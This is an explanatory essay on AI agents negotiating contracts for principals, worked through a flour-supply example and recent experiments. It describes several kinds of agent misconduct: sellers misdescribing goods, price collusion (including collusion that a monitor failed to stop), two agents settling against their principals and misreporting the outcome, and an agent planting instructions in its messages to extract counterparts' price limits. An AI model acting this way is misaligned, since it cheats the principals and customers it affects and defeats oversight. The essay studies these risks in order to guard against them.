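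Strict loyalty is easiest to defend when both sides have equally good agents, which they often will not. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly tested giving some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair, which suggests that a principal may not notice that her agent is losing and so would have no reason to replace it.

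A more moderate view, which we can call bounded loyalty, is that the agent should take its principal's side but must not lie to the counterpart and should show it some consideration. Lawyers' professional rules are roughly in line with this view, as is the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models. One argument for it is that people cannot authorise an agent to do what they may not do themselves. If the mill's owner may not lie about her costs to get a higher price, her agent may not do so for her.

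Another argument appeals to the principals' own interests. If agents reliably told the truth, the chain could accept a claim of higher costs without an audit, and honest mills would not lose good deals because others lie.

The most demanding view is that an agent should give some weight to everyone's welfare, including the counterpart's. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracts between selfish agents leave losses that no rule can remove, but that agents that care about each other's results can avoid them.

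### Putting a number on concern

Huang and colleagues describe an agent's concern for others with a single number, λ. The agent chooses the action that maximises

*u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own side's payoff and *W* is the sum of all the payoffs, including its own. A selfish agent has a λ of 0. At a λ of 1, a dollar for the counterpart counts half as much as a dollar for the agent's principal, because the principal's dollar appears in both terms. As λ grows, the agent comes close to maximising the total and ignoring who gets it.

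Suppose the mill can save 1 dollar a sack by cutting the heat treatment short. Nobody can prove it afterwards, but it costs the chain 4 dollars a sack in spoiled bread. This changes the value of the mill's formula by 1 + λ(1 − 4), or 1 − 3λ. A selfish agent therefore cuts the treatment short, while an agent with a λ above one third treats the flour properly. A developer could in principle calculate how much concern an agent needs for a given kind of deal.

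In the general argument, a contract sorts all possible states of the world into groups. It cannot distinguish between the states within a group, so a single rule has to cover all of them. Huang and colleagues call a group "incontractible" if no single combination of actions gives the best total in every state it contains. For example, if a court cannot verify the mill's costs, then costs of 13 and 17 dollars a sack fall into the same group. But the mill should deliver if its cost is 13, and the chain should buy elsewhere for 15 if the mill's cost is 17.

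The theorem concerns the Nash equilibria of the game that a contract creates, which are the combinations of actions where neither side can gain by changing only its own action. Under a condition called strict incontractibility, no contract lets selfish agents achieve the best possible total on average, even if they always play the best available equilibrium.

### How much the theorem adds

The condition is that, under every contract, there is a positive probability of a state in which no efficient combination of actions is an equilibrium. The conclusion adds little to this assumption beyond taking an average. In those states, even the best equilibrium gives less than the best total, and in all other states an equilibrium cannot give more than the best total, so the average must fall short.

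The theorem's corollary sets a single minimum loss for all contracts. The model has finitely many states and actions, so the loss is at least the probability of the rarest state multiplied by the smallest possible shortfall. Better contracts therefore cannot bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, although the minimum may be tiny.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on when the condition holds, and a group of states being incontractible is not enough to satisfy it. Ordinary damages lead the mill to the efficient choice at either cost, even though the court never sees the mill's books. Huang and colleagues formally exclude this case, because they require the agents to face the same game, with the same payoffs, in every state of a group. The mill's payoffs differ between the two states, and the mill knows which state it is in.

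The condition is more plausible for the shortened heat treatment. If a court cannot detect the poor treatment, it cannot calculate damages for it, and a clause requiring proper treatment has no effect if nobody can show a breach. Huang and colleagues accept that their result fails when a contract can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, or can cover everything relevant. They consider the second case unrealistic, which seems fair for most services and many goods.

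Nothing in the model is unforeseen, though. The agents share a complete list of states and know how likely each one is, and only the contract's language is too coarse. The model therefore doesn't show that concern for others would help with an event like the toxin, but that is a reasonable inference, since an agent that cares about the total can apply that aim to an event nobody listed.

The claim that caring agents close the gap is also true almost by definition. If every agent maximises the total payoff, the combination of actions with the best total is an equilibrium. But concern for others does not help in every game. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work proving that altruism makes the results worse in congestion games, in which players choose among shared routes or resources.

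### What the agents did

Huang and colleagues tested their argument with two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too. The researchers also let each player choose between high and low effort, which a contract could not cover because its enforcer could not observe effort.

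Five models played 30 scenarios of each game, five times per condition. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some had neither instruction. They played without a contract, with an unenforced agreement in ordinary language, or with a contract that a coding agent turned into software and the system enforced. The table shows average efficiency scores, out of a best possible 100, in the games with hidden effort.

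| Game and contract | Selfish | No instruction | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary language | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, ordinary language | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced code | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Selfish agents with enforced contracts kept the terms that the software could check. They cooperated in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but often with low effort. They trailed the agents that maximised the total by 60 points or more, but by only 16 in simpler versions without hidden effort, and that smaller gap was not statistically significant. This fits the claim that selfish agents do harm through the actions a contract doesn't cover.

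The near-perfect scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Those agents had instructions to maximise the total, which is what the score measured, so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. It also comes from games in which both players were equally cooperative.

The middle column is more surprising. Agents with neither instruction scored 88.7 and 94.4 after making an unenforced agreement, about as well as with enforced code in one game and better in the other. Yet the same models show little sign of caring about the total. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's λ from simpler games without a contract, and it was indistinguishable from zero for all but GPT-4o, the oldest of the five.

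One explanation is that these models keep promises even though they otherwise put little weight on the other side's payoff. An agreement in words can include a promise of high effort, which the software could not enforce. If this explanation is right, an agent that keeps its word may recover most of what a caring agent would, which favours bounded loyalty. But telling the agents to be selfish largely removed the benefit. The same may have happened in ContractSim, where agents told to maximise their own payoff often broke their contracts.

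In a longer experiment, agents fished every month from a shared pond that could run out of fish. Moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the group's total gain by about 120, while agreements in ordinary language raised it by about 30. Contracts enforced by code did not raise it. Agents often wrote catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. When a coded contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. Selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28.2% of rounds, but the software stopped them.

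Prosocial agents were still beneficial when the fish grew back at a random rate. This is some evidence that concern for others helps even when conditions vary, although the agents knew from the start that they were managing a pond.

### What concern costs when only one side has it

Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse and take more than its share. The flour deal shows how this could happen to the chain. Suppose the law excuses the mill. At a price of *p*, the chain gains 16 − *p* a sack and the two sides together gain 3. If the chain buys elsewhere at 15 dollars, it gains 1, which is also the total. An agent with concern λ therefore accepts the mill's price if

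16 − *p* + 3λ ≥ 1 + λ, or *p* ≤ 15 + 2λ.

A selfish agent pays no more than 15 dollars. With a λ of 1, the chain's agent would pay up to 17 for a sack worth 16 to its principal, because it counts the mill's gain as partly offsetting her loss. An agent that cared only about the total would pay any price.

The mill's agent can also accept less when it cares about the chain. The same calculation puts its lowest price at 13 − 2λ dollars. If the two agents split the difference between their limits, the price is 14 dollars plus the chain's λ minus the mill's. Two agents that care equally therefore settle on 14 dollars, as two selfish agents would, but they have a wider range of acceptable prices. If only the chain's agent cares, with a λ of 1, the price is 15 dollars and the chain gains nothing from the new deal.

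Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before cooperating, to verify that the other side is prosocial. This would be easiest if the concern came from a fixed instruction that both sides could read, as it did in their experiments. But a principal can change an instruction or replace a model after the inspection, so the check would have to cover the agent that carries out the deal as well as the one that signs it. A simpler protection is to make an agent's concern depend on how the other side behaves, much as firms do when they deal with each other repeatedly.

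An agent may also care about the wrong party. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models acted as if other models' welfare mattered, and found that they often did. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for models from other families. Opus 4.8 also showed more regard when the other model expressed more distress.

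Whether AI models have welfare is contested, but the principals bear the gains and losses of a trade. If the chain's agent makes a concession to spare the mill's agent, it spends the owner's money on something she probably did not choose. Two agents running on the same model may also be more lenient with each other than with an agent running on a different one. Cassel and colleagues measured behaviour but could not establish its cause, so it would take a test with real prices to show whether this leniency affects deals.

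### Has the principal agreed to be generous?

Principals differ in what they want. Before Project Deal, one participant told Anthropic that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with a low offer. A developer that gave every agent the same λ would override one of these preferences.

A principal may have good reason to let its agent show some concern for the other side if the concern is mutual. Proper heat treatment costs the mill 1 dollar a sack and saves the chain 4. Suppose the chain can just as often spend 1 dollar to save the mill 4. If both agents do this, each principal spends 1 dollar and saves 4, so both have reason to agree to it when they sign. The case is much weaker for a one-off purchase, or for a concession on price, which gives one side exactly what it takes from the other.

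An agent could ask its principal about each concession, but asking would often be more trouble than the few dollars at stake are worth. She could set a limit in advance, for example by allowing the agent to spend up to 200 dollars a year on favours that save the mill at least twice as much. The choice would still be hers, and the agent would have some freedom when something unexpected happens.

Anthropic appears to be considering similar questions. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was asking law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as learning how to defend a client without crushing the other side. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. It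 is also weighing how often an agent should consult its user, and how to keep an agent sceptical of its counterparts without making it paranoid.

One idea is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) compares this document to a power of attorney. It could also state how generous the agent may be, so that a counterpart that saw it would know what to expect. The details come from unnamed people close to Anthropic, which declined to comment, so it is not yet clear what norms the company will adopt.

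### The price of consideration in a book market

*Project Swap* (2026), the second of Anthropic's trading experiments, gives a rough idea of how much people lose when their agents consider the other side. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their tastes and sent an agent to trade for them. Colliander reports that 201 people took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked.

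The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with the stronger Opus made about six times as much difference. 凤凰网 describes how some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one. So principals in this market lost little on average when agents were considerate, but the loss fell on particular people.

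Other results suggest that ruthlessness earns little. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The researcher Michelle Vaccaro ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and Colliander reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. But an agent could be warm without caring about the other side's payoff, and could use its warmth to drive a hard bargain.

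None of these markets included an unforeseen event that put one side at the other's mercy. A ruthless agent might gain far more when the chain has three days of flour left than when two colleagues swap novels.

Project Swap also shows that an agent may know little about what people want. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent correctly predicted which of two books its principal preferred in 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly. An agent usually knows even less about the counterpart's principal. If it also tries to serve her interests, it may give up something its own principal values to get her something she hardly wants. An agent can avoid lying without knowing what she wants, which is another point in favour of bounded loyalty.

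### Applying the three views to the flour deal

The table shows what each agent would disclose and what price it would seek after the toxin, if the law excuses the mill. Under concern for everyone, it assumes the agents care only about the total.

| View | Mill's agent discloses | Chain's agent discloses | Price sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict loyalty | The regulator's order, but not its cost | Only what lowers the price | Mill just under 15, chain just over 13 |
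| Bounded loyalty | The order, and a true cost or none | True alternatives or none | The best each can get honestly |
| Concern for everyone | The order and its cost of 13 | The other supplier's price of 15 | No preference, so they need a rule |

Agents that care only about the total reach a deal quickly, because they want the flour to come from the cheaper supplier and have no reason to hide anything. But the total is 3 dollars a sack at any price, so they need a separate idea of fairness to choose the price, such as an equal split at 14 dollars. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a total can produce unfair outcomes, and their experiments avoided the problem because the outcome with the highest total was also fair.

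Caring about the total doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the mill's cost never rose, a false claim that raises the price from 10 dollars to 14 only moves 4 dollars a sack from the chain to the mill and leaves the total unchanged. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the lie is therefore worth 4 dollars a sack to the mill's agent at any value of λ. The agent would have a reason not to lie only if it also counted the cost of audits and the losses when the chain later rejects honest claims. Bounded loyalty forbids the lie whether or not the agent can foresee these harms. Strict loyalty forbids it only if the lie is likely to hurt the mill, for example because the chain could later get out of paying the new price.

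The chain's mistaken offer of 15.90 is a harder case for bounded loyalty. A strictly loyal agent accepts it. An agent that must also be honest would not be lying if it accepted, since it has said nothing about other suppliers. If the chain's agent asks whether anyone else sells treated flour, the mill's agent may decline to answer, but it must not say no.

It is less clear whether consideration requires the mill's agent to correct the mistake without being asked. The chain has its own agent, which could find the other supplier with a quick search, and 90 cents a sack is a modest loss. But the mill could lose next year's contract if the chain's owner finds out about the extra 900 dollars over the remaining 1,000 sacks. The mill's owner can weigh that better than her agent can, so she should decide, preferably before the agent receives such an offer.

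## How can manipulation and collusion enter when terms are left open?

If the contract price is 10 dollars a sack and the mill's invoice charges 14.80, the owner of the cafe chain can see at once that something is wrong. She can't check the price as easily if her agent had to negotiate it after the toxin. Any price between 13 and 15 dollars beats ending the deal, so her agent could return with 13.20 or 14.80 and describe either as a good result. The difference is 1,600 dollars over the remaining 1,000 sacks. At 14.80, the mill's agent may have bargained well, tricked hers, or fixed the price with other mills, and the invoice would look the same in each case.

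*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an agent has reason to withhold or distort information if its goals differ from its principal's, it knows things the principal doesn't, and it knows how the principal oversees it. An open term makes oversight harder because even a principal who reads every message has no agreed price to compare with the result.

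### Bad deals that people did not notice

Project Deal shows how hard it is to judge a negotiated price, even when nobody cheats. People whose agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse prices than those with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, yet rated their deals as equally fair. To compare the models, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Every agent ran on Opus in two copies, while each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku in the other two. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges.

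The same items came up for sale in several markets. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Buyers represented by Haiku paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 for buyers represented by Opus, though some of that gap may reflect differences in what they bought.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

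The chain's owner would have less evidence to judge by, because she would see one price and never learn what a better agent would have got. In Project Deal, a weaker model cost people more than a tenth of the average price, but the gap may be smaller in ordinary trade. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail bargaining. On flour at 14 dollars a sack, 2% would be 28 cents a sack, or 280 dollars over the rest of the contract.

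### Warm agents and planted instructions

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations with each other over furniture prices, rental contracts and job offers. A separate model scored each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and force).

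Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. When they did reach a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents in the rental and job scenarios. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made but more often failed to reach one. So warmth could help the chain's agent avoid losing the flour deal, but perhaps at a somewhat worse price.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. That side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. An unforeseen event can create this imbalance.

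One competitor's agent planted instructions in its messages that led other agents to reveal what they were willing to offer. It was among the best at claiming value for itself but ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its counterparts were, which lowered its overall score because the competition counted satisfaction. A mill that never expects to deal with the chain again would not face that penalty.

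Revealing a price limit does little harm while the price is fixed. Once the price is open, a mill that learns the chain would pay up to 15 dollars can ask for just under 15 instead of 14, which costs the chain almost 1,000 dollars. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test these tactics systematically, and newer models may resist such messages better than the models in the February 2025 competition did.

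### Persuasion and misdescribed goods

A counterpart can also change an agent's mind by ordinary persuasion. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,400 simulations, run at the software company Salesforce, of a social network with 18 to 42 agents. A single persuader could shift the whole network because the agents it convinced began to repeat its argument. Agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages, although separate questions showed that their choices had changed.

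In another experiment, a seller's agent tried to move a buyer's agent away from its preferred product, such as from one car to another. Adding pictures made the sales pitch about 17% more effective than text alone. Most safety tests use only text, so a principal could easily overlook this weakness. The mill's agent might send photographs of spoiled loaves to argue for a more expensive flour. The chain's agent could refuse if the contract named the type of flour, but if the contract required only "suitable flour", the photographs might persuade the agent to switch.

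Sellers can also lie about what they deliver. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which only the seller knew a product's quality before the sale. Honestly selling a high-quality product earned the seller $4, while selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6 and cost the buyer $4. Buyers could leave bad ratings, but all the sellers still planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them.

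In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a guarantee. For a product advertised as high quality, the seller put up 8 dollars. The buyer could pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the 8 dollars if it proved false. A seller who lies under the guarantee earns 6 − 8*d* dollars on average, where *d* is the chance of a challenge, so an honest seller earns more when *d* is above one quarter. Misdescribed products fell from about 46 of 357 sales to 14 of 462, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

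Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages about financial trouble. Guarantees eliminated deception when the messages described higher platform fees, the case closest to the mill's position after the toxin, but barely reduced it when they described a price war. Each condition had only five runs, all with the old model GPT-4o, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

A guarantee works only for a claim that someone can later show to be true or false. The mill could put up money to back "this flour was heat-treated" or "our cost is 13 dollars" if an auditor is allowed to check. It could not back "14 dollars is a fair price" this way unless the contract had already defined a fair price.

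### Rivals that keep prices high

Collusion occurs when two or more agents work together at someone else's expense. In its familiar form, agents of competing firms keep prices high, and their customers pay more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss strategy; tacit collusion, in which they adapt to each other's actions; and steganographic collusion, in which they hide signals in innocent-looking messages.

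Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents could keep prices high without exchanging messages. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each received past prices and its own sales data, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Nobody suggested that they cooperate or told them their rival was a computer program.

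Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the agent's instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version included a repeated reminder to protect profitability, and the other included a note that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions. With the profitability reminder, profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned.

The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Agents also tended to cut their prices for several periods after a rival did, which makes undercutting less attractive. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

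This matters for open terms because a mill that has agreed to a fixed price can't change it in response to other mills' prices while the contract lasts. If the price can change whenever something unexpected happens, the mill's agent has reason to watch what the other mills charge.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers traded with five buyers over 30 rounds, and the sellers could message each other. Each seller had costs of 80 dollars, and each buyer valued the goods at 100. In some sessions, a second model watched the messages for collusion, and the sellers knew they could lose their licence. In others, a message from the chief executive threatened to shut down any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 sellers.

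| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 612.82 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 450.60 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 364.69 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | 96.26 | 377.81 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 449.89 |

With messages, the sellers' asking prices rose and became more alike. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the margins of error with and without messages overlap. Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 dollars, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from 80 to 100 would balance supply and demand, so a price slightly above 90 is weak evidence of collusion.

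The pressure for profit had a much clearer effect, and the overseer did almost nothing to reduce it. But it didn't make the sellers richer. Those who held out for high prices often earned less in total, so this collusion could hurt their principals as well as their customers.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one developer's models. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post about a simulated auction, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Real markets also provide evidence, though with older kinds of software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

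### Two agents against their own principals

Both agents could also settle a gap in a way that benefits them but harms the people they act for. Suppose the developers of both flour agents reward them for closing disputes quickly. The agents could end the contract without damages and report that the regulator's order had made delivery impractical. Delivery at 14 dollars a sack would have left the buyer and the seller each 1 dollar a sack better off, so each loses 1,000 dollars.

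Normally, each side's agent is a check on the other, because it has a reason to object to a false claim. When the agents collude, their reports agree, which makes both look more reliable, so either owner is unlikely to complain.

The agents could collude without a secret plan, since both might prefer an easy agreement because of how their developers trained them, or share a mistaken idea of what their principals want. For example, they could agree to skip a laboratory test because neither had instructions to insist on one, and the chain would then risk getting bad bread and the mill would risk a lawsuit.

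Researchers have hardly tested this kind of collusion. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) comes fairly close by testing whether agents stay loyal to their principals while talking to somebody with different interests. It checks whether agents leak private facts or give in to ultimatums, and whether they still help their own principals, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything. But the other side in these tests is trying to win, whereas a colluding counterpart would try to help the agent finish.

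*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related case in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. The buyer loses even though no one agreed to anything, but in this case the buyer's agent is a victim rather than a participant.

An experiment on the second kind of collusion would need two agents with a shared reason to settle badly, such as a reward for speed. It would also need a gap in the contract where a better deal for both principals was available. The researchers could then compare what the agents agreed on with what they reported.

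### When every mill asks for 14 dollars

Suppose five mills each supply a different buyer at 10 dollars a sack. The regulator orders all of them to heat-treat their flour, and by evening all five mills' agents have asked for 14 dollars. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but it does not usually forbid them from responding separately to the same event. The buyers need to know whether the agents agreed on 14 dollars or each arrived at it separately.

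The price alone proves very little about collusion. If every mill's cost is now 13 dollars a sack, and every buyer could get flour from outside the region for 15, splitting the difference equally gives 14 in each case. Five agents could easily arrive at that price separately, especially if they run on the same model. Each mill's margin has also fallen, from 3 dollars a sack to 1.

Buyers would learn more if the mills' costs differed. A mill with a cost of *c* that splits the gains equally would ask for (*c* + 15)/2. If a modern mill's cost is 11 dollars and an old mill's is 14, they should ask for 13 and 14.50. If both ask for 14, the rise in their own costs doesn't explain the matching prices. The modern mill may still have acted alone, by overstating its cost or by copying a price it saw elsewhere.

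The buyers could also watch whether the mills try to win each other's customers. If the modern mill has spare capacity, it could offer 13.50 to another mill's customer and earn 2.50 on each extra sack. If no mill makes such an offer for months, the mills are probably not competing, though they may just fear a price war, as the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment did. Such restraint is less likely with five mills than with two, because collusion generally gets harder to sustain as the number of firms grows. Messages between the mills' agents about prices or customers would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

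Because the agents are software, an investigator could restore each one to its state on the morning of the order and run it again many times with the other mills' prices hidden. If it still quotes about 14, the common shock is enough to explain the price. If it quotes 13.30 when the other prices are hidden but 14 when it sees them, those prices influenced it, and the investigator could then test whether it would punish a mill that charged less. Fish and colleagues used a similar method when they replaced the agents' notes, but nobody seems to have used it on a real dispute. The test would require the exact model, instructions and data that the agent had at the time.

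### What the remedies cost

Logs make such a test possible, and they are cheap to store. But investigators shouldn't rely on the agents' explanations. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model's reasoning included an explicit intention to cooperate, but it did not match how the model set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level. A useful log therefore has to record what the agent saw, what it offered and what it agreed to. The log will also contain the principal's price limits, so a shared archive of all the mills' logs could help the mills collude.

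An independent reviewer could catch bad bargains and collusion between the agents. Suppose a review costs 50 dollars, a bad settlement costs the chain 1,000 dollars, and the reviewer catches half of bad settlements. The review is worthwhile if the chance of a bad settlement is above 10%. For a dispute over one late delivery, a review would cost more than it could save, so the owner might have a small random sample of these settlements checked instead. The reviewer should work out an acceptable range of prices before reading the agents' conversation. Otherwise, the reviewer may accept the same argument that the chain's agent accepted.

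Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at an average of $89.37, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 alone, but the mixed group earned the highest total profit. These differences were within the margins of error. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two firms used different pricing agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, so how the agents differ may matter more than which models they use. A principal who gives up the best model for variety may also get worse deals, like the people whom Haiku represented in Project Deal.

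Using different models makes more sense for the two sides of one contract, because it reduces the risk that the agents share blind spots or are lenient towards a copy of the same model. The owner can choose her own agent but not the mill's, so she could at least use a different model for the review.

Limits on messages can make explicit collusion harder. When Agrawal and colleagues punished sellers by limiting their messages to five characters, the sellers coordinated less, though some kept signalling with arrows and emojis. But a ban on all contact would also stop the mills from sharing advice on how to treat contaminated grain. It would be better to let their agents discuss treatment methods but forbid them to discuss prices or customers. Even this would not prevent tacit collusion, which needs no messages.

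The chain's agent and the mill's agent have to talk to fill a gap that nobody foresaw. The chain could protect itself by keeping the owner's limit in a separate program that only checks whether an offer is acceptable. The bargaining agent can't reveal a number it doesn't have, though a patient counterpart might work it out by making many offers. This also makes the agent less flexible, and it may miss a good trade because it can't judge how much room it has to negotiate.

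Principals can also change their own instructions with almost no effort. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, a threat from the sellers' own side to shut down agents with low margins had the largest effect on prices. A mill's owner could instead tell her agent to base any new price on the mill's own documented costs and not to coordinate with competitors. A reviewer could then check the agent's conduct against these instructions. They would not guarantee good behaviour, because even the milder instructions in Fish and colleagues' experiment led to high prices.

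## What should agents do when they cannot agree?

Agents can also fail their principals by making no deal. If the law excuses the mill after the toxin and the agents cannot agree on a new price, the two firms together lose 2,000 dollars over the remaining 1,000 sacks. Economists have found several reasons why sensible bargainers can fail to agree.

### When honesty costs more than the deal is worth

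*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a theorem that limits what any renegotiation can achieve. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for the goods and can't be sure that a trade would benefit both, no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The proof uses continuous ranges of values.

Suppose the mill's cost is either 10 or 14 dollars a sack, and the chain's other supplier charges either 11 or 15. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. The mill should keep supplying the chain unless its cost is 14 and the other supplier charges 11. The gain is 5 dollars a sack in one case and 1 dollar in two, so the average across all four is 1.75 dollars.

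A mill with a cost of 10 could claim 14. It would then make a deal only half the time, when the chain's other supplier charges 15, but the price would have to average at least 14, or mills whose cost really is 14 would refuse to take part. Lying would therefore earn the mill at least 4 dollars half the time, or 2 dollars on average, so it must earn at least as much by telling the truth. Likewise, a chain whose other supplier charges 15 could claim 11, so it too must gain at least 2 dollars by telling the truth. The mill has the low cost half the time, and the chain has the expensive supplier half the time, so for both to be honest they must together gain at least 1 + 1 = 2 dollars a sack on average. Making every deal that benefits both sides would yield only 1.75, so some of those deals must fail.

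Reducing uncertainty can remove the problem. If the mill's cost were 12 or 14 dollars and the other supplier charged 13 or 15, paying both sides enough to be honest would take 1 dollar on average, less than the 1.25 dollars the deals would yield. An invoice that rules out the extremes could therefore make a deal possible without revealing the exact cost.

### Two agents that cannot move

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by making it impossible to concede. Suppose the chain's owner sets up her agent so that it cannot pay more than 13.50 dollars a sack. If the mill's agent is free to concede, it does best to accept 13.50, and the chain gains 1.50 a sack instead of the 1 dollar it would get from an equal split. The mill's owner can do the same by forbidding any price below 14.50, but if both owners set these limits, no price satisfies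 both.

Let *q* be the chance that the other owner has set such a limit. Setting one earns 1.50 × (1 − *q*) on average, while staying flexible earns (1 − *q*) + 0.50*q*. Setting a limit is better when *q* is below one half, so each owner has reason to set one if she thinks the other probably hasn't. If each sets a limit half the time, a quarter of their disputes end in deadlock.

Software makes such limits easy to set, and the payment mandates that protect an owner from overspending can have the same effect. An owner could instead have her agent check with her when it reaches the limit. That makes deadlock less likely but gives up some bargaining power, because a counterpart that knows she can raise the limit has less reason to concede.

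### Two fair prices

Agents that want to cooperate may still follow different principles of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents trained by separate developers who did not coordinate. In one of its games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. An agent that maximises the total chooses B, while one that tries to help the worse-off player chooses S. When these two agents meet, they get nothing, even though both principles are reasonable.

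In the flour deal, the chain's agent might propose splitting the 6 dollars of extra cost equally, which would set the price at 13 dollars. The mill's agent might propose splitting the 2 dollars of gain from continuing equally, which would set the price at 14 dollars.

| Price | Chain's loss since the toxin | Mill's loss since the toxin | Chain's gain over ending the deal | Mill's gain over ending the deal |
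|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each agent can show that its price treats both sides equally by its own measure. Their prices differ by $1 a sack, but they will lose $2 a sack if the talks fail.

If the law excuses the mill from delivering, equal gains has a practical advantage over equal losses. When the mill's cost is *c*, equal losses gives a price of 10 + (*c* − 7)/2, which is less than *c* whenever *c* is above 13, so the mill would rather stop delivering. Equal gains gives a price of (*c* + 15)/2, which covers the mill's cost without exceeding the market price whenever the mill is the cheaper supplier.

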